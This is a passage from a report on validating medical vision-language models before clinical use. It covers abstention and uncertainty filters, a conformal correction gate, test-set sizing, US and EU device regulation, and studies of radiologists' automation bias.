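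A model could decline to answer when the image lacks the necessary information. The most direct medical test of this idea used 200 skin images with the main lesion masked.

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that when the lesion was not visible, MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Asking the model to describe the image first raised the share of cases in which it declined to diagnose from 12% to 72%. A hospital would also need to know how often the same prompt makes the model decline when the lesion is visible.

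*AbstentionBench* (2025), a text-only benchmark, found that larger models were no better at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and that interventions to make models reason more made them worse at it. On MediQ, its medical dataset, models recognised almost none of the unanswerable questions.

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and refer the case if the answers vary. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times, with randomness turned up. They grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated

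$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i P_i \log_{10} P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. The result is 0 if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if they all differ. Rejecting every question above 0.3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but left only 334 questions. GPT-4.1 kept 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%, going by the results for the two datasets (the paper's summary gives 63.8%).

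GPT-4.1's accuracy on the larger dataset rose by 13 points, about 11 of which came from the filter rejecting most of the questions about abnormalities, which the model usually got wrong. Within the easy categories, which asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane and the organ, accuracy rose by only 2 or 3 points. GPT-4.1 still answered 28 of the 31 remaining abnormality questions incorrectly, making consistent, confident errors on the kind of question that matters most to a clinic.

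The 0.3 threshold also hardly works for yes/no questions. With two possible answers, 15 replies exceed it only if they split 8 to 7, since even a 9 to 6 split gives 0.292. A hospital would have to set a separate threshold for these questions. The method cost about $0.72 per question and roughly doubled the waiting time, to about 6 seconds.

Software with access to token probabilities can estimate confidence from one answer, but the estimate may be little better than guessing. In *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on four medical models. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, which is 50% for guessing. Average token probability scored 51.3%, and semantic entropy scored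 57.4%.

For the original MedGemma-4B, average token probability scored below 50% in all four tests, so the model tended to assign higher probability to its hallucinations than to its sound answers. For MedGemma 1.5, the measure scored between 57% and 69%. A referral rule based on token probability that helped with the newer model would have done worse than random with the older one.

Their own detector, CEBaG, scored 67.9%. It computes

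$$\text{CEBaG} = \sigma\left(1 + \frac{|G|}{L}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $G$ is the change in the whole answer's log-probability when the model sees the image. Nearly all of its performance comes from $\sigma$, which scored 67.0% alone.

The formula isn't well suited to detecting text dominance. It rates an answer as more suspicious when the image has a larger effect on it, so an answer taken entirely from a report gets no penalty for ignoring the X-ray. The score is also zero for any single-token answer, because $\sigma$ is zero. *VIHD* (2026) instead adjusts semantic entropy by intervening on the visual input at the layers that depend on it most, which is closer to what is needed to detect text dominance.

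Measuring uncertainty can't reveal the error in the effusion example, because the old report makes the answer wrong and confident. At a 95% probability of no, 15 repeated answers would contain fewer than one yes on average, so the case would stay well below the threshold. Other evidence suggests the problem is general. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, steady answers that didn't need the image had low entropy, and Lotfinia and colleagues found that confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on the region a radiologist had marked. Disagreement between the answers with and without the report is a better reason to refer a case than low confidence.

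### Correcting an answer within a harm budget

The last option is to replace the model's answer automatically. Pham Cong and colleagues designed GUARD for frozen models that are missing some of their inputs, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) model that receives only a few of the usual 12 leads. GUARD finds labelled cases similar to the new one and blends their outcomes with the model's prediction. A separate gate then selects either the blended prediction or the original.

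The gate gives each proposed correction a score and applies it only if the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. To set the threshold, the developer tries the corrections on $n$ labelled cases that played no part in building the system. A correction counts as harmful if it increases the prediction error, measured by a loss function, by more than a chosen tolerance. If $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ cases that receive a harmful correction and $\alpha$ is the harm budget, GUARD uses the lowest threshold for which

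$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With $k$ harmful corrections, $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is $k/n$, and the rule simplifies to

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator comes from assuming that the next patient's correction will be harmful. With 199 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, $k+1$ can be at most 10, so the threshold may allow up to 9 harmful corrections. With 18 cases, even $k=0$ gives 1/19, or 5.3%, which exceeds the budget. At this budget, GUARD therefore never acts with fewer than 19 cases.

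Conformal risk control guarantees that the probability of applying a harmful correction to a new case is at most $\alpha$, even if the gate's score is poor. A poor score only makes the corrections less useful.

Pham Cong and colleagues tested GUARD with a 20% budget. On ECGs with missing leads, it raised accuracy by 16.5 points and made harmful corrections in 15.0% of cases. Correcting every case raised accuracy only slightly more, by 17.0 points, but made harmful corrections in 23.9% of cases.

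The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it limits harmful corrections as a share of all cases, including those that GUARD leaves alone. If GUARD corrects 10% of cases, a 5% budget allows half of those corrections to be harmful. Across the benchmarks, between 17% and 32% of its corrections were harmful.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose the report contradicts the X-ray in 1% of cases. GUARD could make a harmful correction in every one of them and add only one percentage point towards a 5% limit. A calibration set of 199 cases would contain about two such conflicts, far too few to reveal the problem.

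Calibration cases must also resemble the cases the system is used on. When Pham Cong and colleagues reused a complete GUARD system under a different pattern of missing inputs, harm reached 52% on a dataset of muscle signals, exceeding the 20% budget. A new scanner or a change in how doctors write reports could break the guarantee in the same way.

None of the experiments involved contradictory inputs, which are harder to handle than missing ones. Software can detect a missing ECG lead and apply a correction built for that case, but it has no comparable way to detect that a report is out of date. In the effusion example, GUARD might even strengthen the error. If the old report dominates the model's internal representation, the most similar labelled cases will be other patients with "no effusion" in their reports, and most of those patients won't have an effusion.

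The threshold rule could be more useful for referral than for correction. A developer could use $k$ to count the wrong answers that pass without review, and refer more cases until the rule holds. By the earlier estimate, referring only the cases in which GPT-5's answers with and without the text differ would let through about 6 wrong answers in every 100 ordinary cases. That exceeds a 5% limit, so the hospital would also have to refer some cases in which the two answers agree.

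## Validation and change control before clinical use

A referral threshold that works for one setup may fail for another, so a hospital has to validate the whole configuration its doctors will use. The configuration consists of the model version, image processing, prompt, any adapter, the outside checks and their thresholds, and the records the hospital's software attaches to each image.

A small change to one part of a system can have large effects. In the forged-prescription study, adding one statement lowered some flip rates and raised others, and a new adapter undermined the checks in the rule-based supervision study. A hospital that uses a closed service needs either a contract that keeps the model version the same or a schedule for repeating its tests.

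### A test plan

| Test set | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Uses local images, notes and questions as they normally arrive | A wrong answer, or refusal of a legitimate question |
| Conflicting text | Replaces a correct report with one stating the opposite finding | A correct answer becomes wrong |
| Rewordings | Asks the same question in other words that local doctors use | The answer changes |
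| Wrong assertions | Has a user insist on a wrong answer over several messages | A correct answer becomes wrong |
| Correct text | Adds a true report, or a user who rightly corrects the model | The model stays wrong, or drops a correct answer |

A configuration that ignores all text would do well on conflicting text and wrong assertions, and only the last test would reveal the problem. One that ignores the image could do well on rewordings, so the tester should also run the text-only baseline. The tester should count referred cases separately, because a system that refers every case never gives a wrong answer.

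The final test cases must also be new. If a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 300 cases and keeps the best one, some of that prompt's advantage will be luck, so those cases can't provide a fair estimate of its failure rate.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a configuration fails on a share $p$ of conflicting cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

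$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is under 1%, a tester needs 299 cases with no failures. With one failure, the tester needs about 470 cases, and with two, about 630. The rule of three estimates the number of cases needed with no failures by dividing 3 by the target failure rate. The 3 is a rounded value of $\ln 20$, which is about 2.996.

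Each kind of failure needs its own test cases, since 300 rewordings without a failure provide no evidence about false reports. Four sets of 300 make 1,200 cases. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that all four bounds hold at once, it needs about 440 cases per set without a failure, or 1,750 in total.

Ordinary cases need a different standard, because even the radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study would have made an error well before reaching 300 cases. A hospital can instead compare the system's error rate with that of its own doctors on the same images.

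Conflict tests also need more images than the formula gives, because only answers that were right at first can become wrong. GPT-5 was right on 67% of X-rays without text in the swap test, so a tester would need about 450 X-rays to get 300 usable ones. If one case in 100 has a contradictory report, testers would have to go through 30,000 cases to find 300 natural conflicts. They therefore have to construct most conflicts themselves, and should make them harder to spot than a prescription with placeholder names.

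Most of the published studies are too small to support a claim of this kind. The last column shows the lowest upper bound each study could have reached with a perfect result.

| Study | Cases | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| FundusExpert, per finding | 50 | 5.8% |
| *Consistent but Dangerous*, MIMIC-CXR | 98 | 3.0% |
| Consistency adapter, MIMIC-CXR | 158 | 1.9% |
| MC-CXR | 240 | 1.2% |
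| Forged prescription | 400 | 0.7% |
| Swap test | 1,000 | 0.3% |

None of these results was perfect. The consistency adapter left 7 flips among 158 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The usable sample in MC-CXR is also smaller than it looks, because one of its models had only 20 correct answers to begin with. Even if all 20 had stayed correct, that model's true failure rate could have been as high as 14%.

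The formula assumes independent cases, but many large totals include related ones. The forged-prescription study started from 6,488 correct answers, all from the same 400 questions. PSF-Med averages more than nine rewordings per X-ray. Questions about the same blurry film tend to fail together, so it is safest to count patients. The result also applies only to patients like those in the test. A hospital with different scanners at its two sites can't assume that 300 clean cases at one site cover the other.

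### The rules in the United States

Software that reads an X-ray is a medical device under US law, even when a doctor makes the final decision. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016, but only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software isn't intended to process or analyze a medical image, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

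In January, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on the exemption. The FDA commissioner presented the revision as promoting AI innovation, although Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. The image criterion comes from the statute, so revising the guidance can't remove it.

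Once the FDA has authorized a device, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan is a way to get some changes authorized in advance. The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) dates from August 2025 and asks for three things:

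- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination

In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the manufacturer to make detection faster by retraining, as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. The retrained system was 20% faster and statistically equivalent in performance, so it needed no new submission. The plan did not cover using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug, so that change required a new submission.

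These plans are optional, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the recommendations for them as nonbinding. But according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), departing from an authorized plan may make the device adulterated or misbranded, which are legal grounds for FDA action.

Broader guidance on AI devices has moved more slowly. The FDA published a draft in January 2025 that covers design, maintenance, documentation and bias. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft also covers how a manufacturer should describe its plans to monitor performance after release. The FDA later put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance.

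### The rules in the European Union

In the EU, a medical AI product is subject to both the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, and the AI Act, which adds requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), is the main guide to how the two laws apply together. An AI device counts as high-risk if an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check it before sale, and the MDCG notes that this is true of most AI medical devices.

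The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices on August 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, passed in July 2026, postponed this to August 2, 2028. High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, outside product law, must meet the requirements from December 2, 2027. Lawmakers cited delays in establishing technical standards and national assessment bodies as reasons for the changes.

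A device already on the market on the relevant date comes under the new requirements only if its design changes significantly from that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, which may affect some public hospitals. The MDCG applies "placing on the market" to each individual product, not to a product type, so a copy sold after the relevant date would not qualify for the exception for older devices, even if the vendor had sold identical copies for years.

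The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, which would have made device law the main framework for them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The July regulation didn't adopt this proposal, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from an industry association that had lobbied for a single set of rules, confirms that devices stayed under the high-risk requirements. However, the regulation lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

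On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate AI requirements for medical devices. It also proposed that certain updates no longer trigger a full new assessment, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. These proposals are a negotiating position, not yet law.

### Changing a prompt, an adapter or a threshold

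Neither system has a specific rule for prompts. In the webinar, the FDA named three kinds of change that generally suit a plan: better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of the same kind of input, and adaptation to a subgroup of the intended patients. The MDCG's answers depend on whether a change is a "substantial modification", which the AI Act defines as one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. The table applies these tests to the changes a developer is most likely to make.

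| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Not named; depends on the effect on safety and effectiveness | Not named; depends on whether it is a substantial modification |
| Adapter trained on new data | Closest to the retraining category, so a plan could cover it | Possibly a planned change, if the first assessment covered it |
| Referral threshold | Not named; a plan could allow it within fixed performance limits | Not named; possibly a planned change |
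| New base model | Probably a new submission and a new plan | Probably a new assessment |

A prompt edit can do harm even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Both tests depend on a change's effect, and one sentence in a prompt has moved a model's flip rate by 30 points. A manufacturer that expects to revise its prompt could include those revisions in the plan, with the five test sets as the protocol and a maximum failure rate for each.

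Setting a threshold that refers fewer cases saves doctors' time but lets more errors through. The FDA's imaging example suggests a workable rule that lets the manufacturer adjust the threshold as long as the share of wrong answers passing without review stays below a fixed limit.

The FDA asks whether a change to an adapter will apply to every customer or only locally, and whether staff or software will make it. A vendor could therefore propose a separate adapter for each hospital, though FDA staff advise discussing local and automatic changes with the agency first. A change control plan covers only the device version that the FDA authorized with it. Replacing MedGemma 1.5 with MedGemma 2 would change nearly everything the original tests measured, so an existing plan probably wouldn't cover it.

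The EU's MDCG doesn't say explicitly whether new adapters for a frozen model can qualify as planned changes. It introduces planned changes as an option for high-risk devices that "continue to learn" after release. A frozen model doesn't learn in use, but its developer may still release a new adapter every few months. In June 2025 the MDCG was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

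Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the obligations of its provider, so a hospital that rewrites a vendor's prompt could become legally responsible for the result. The FDA's guidance on change control plans is written for manufacturers and doesn't explicitly cover a hospital that edits the prompt of an authorized product. The cautious course is to ask the manufacturer whether the prompt is part of the authorized device before editing it.

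A European hospital that builds a tool for its own use faces fewer requirements. If the hospital meets the conditions for in-house devices, no notified body checks the tool, so the MDCG doesn't class it as high-risk. The same frozen model with the same prompt would usually be high-risk if a company sold it. The in-house tool can make the same errors, and the MDCG has promised further guidance because of the risks.

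### Authorized products and studies in clinics

In October 2023, the FDA said that none of the devices on its public list of AI-enabled devices used generative AI or a large language model. In 2025 it said it would explore ways to tag devices built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include vision-language models. The 2023 statement doesn't show whether the FDA has since authorized a vision-language model for reading images or drafting reports. A hospital considering such a product should ask to see the authorization and check the intended use, because permission to flag one urgent finding would not cover drafting a full report. The release of an open model such as MedGemma does not mean the FDA has authorized it.

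*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists at a US academic health system who used a generative model to draft X-ray reports in real clinical work. It compared 11,980 radiographs read with the drafts to the same number read without them. Average reporting time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the studies and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality.

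This is much closer to practice than a benchmark, but the researchers didn't randomize the cases, so other differences between the two groups could have affected reporting time. They also measured accuracy on reports that a radiologist had already corrected, so the result doesn't show how often the model alone fails. The team separately used the model to flag unexpected pneumothorax in 97,651 studies, where it found 72.7% of the important cases with a specificity of 99.9%. A tool like that can move urgent cases up the queue, but a doctor still has to read the films it doesn't flag.

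The study didn't measure what happens when an old report contradicts the X-ray, and even a very large study of ordinary work might include too few of these conflicts to measure their effect. A hospital needs both the constructed tests and the clinical study because they measure different things.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Nearly every safeguard relies on a doctor to catch the remaining errors. Controlled studies suggest that doctors catch far fewer errors when they have already seen the wrong answer. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or other evidence is called automation bias.

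In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much radiologists defer to AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating said to be from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

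| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered much more when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, when it made little difference. Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. Some of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may be because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder. The sample also has the independence problem again, because the 324 readings come from 27 people reading the same 12 images.

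In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

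Some randomly chosen clinicians also saw image-based explanations that highlighted what had influenced the model. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without explanations, and the difference could be due to chance. Some explanations highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Heatmaps are therefore a poor defense against misleading answers.

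These experiments show why it's wrong to estimate how often the model and the doctor will both err by multiplying their error rates. GPT-5 was wrong on 17% of ordinary cases in the swap test, and the radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study were wrong on about 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2.7% of cases. But if doctors responded to the model's errors as the mammogram readers did, 9% of cases would end in error with very experienced doctors and 14% with inexperienced ones. These figures are rough because the tasks differ, but the estimate that assumes independence could be too low by a factor of three to five.

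As a simple precaution, the doctor can record a reading before the software shows the model's answer. This gives up some of the time a draft report saves, and the doctor may still switch to the model's answer afterward, but the first reading is independent and the software can flag any disagreement. Before launch, a hospital can test this by giving its own doctors stored cases in which the model's answers contain known errors, including some caused by outdated reports. It can randomize which doctors see the model's answer before recording their own reading.
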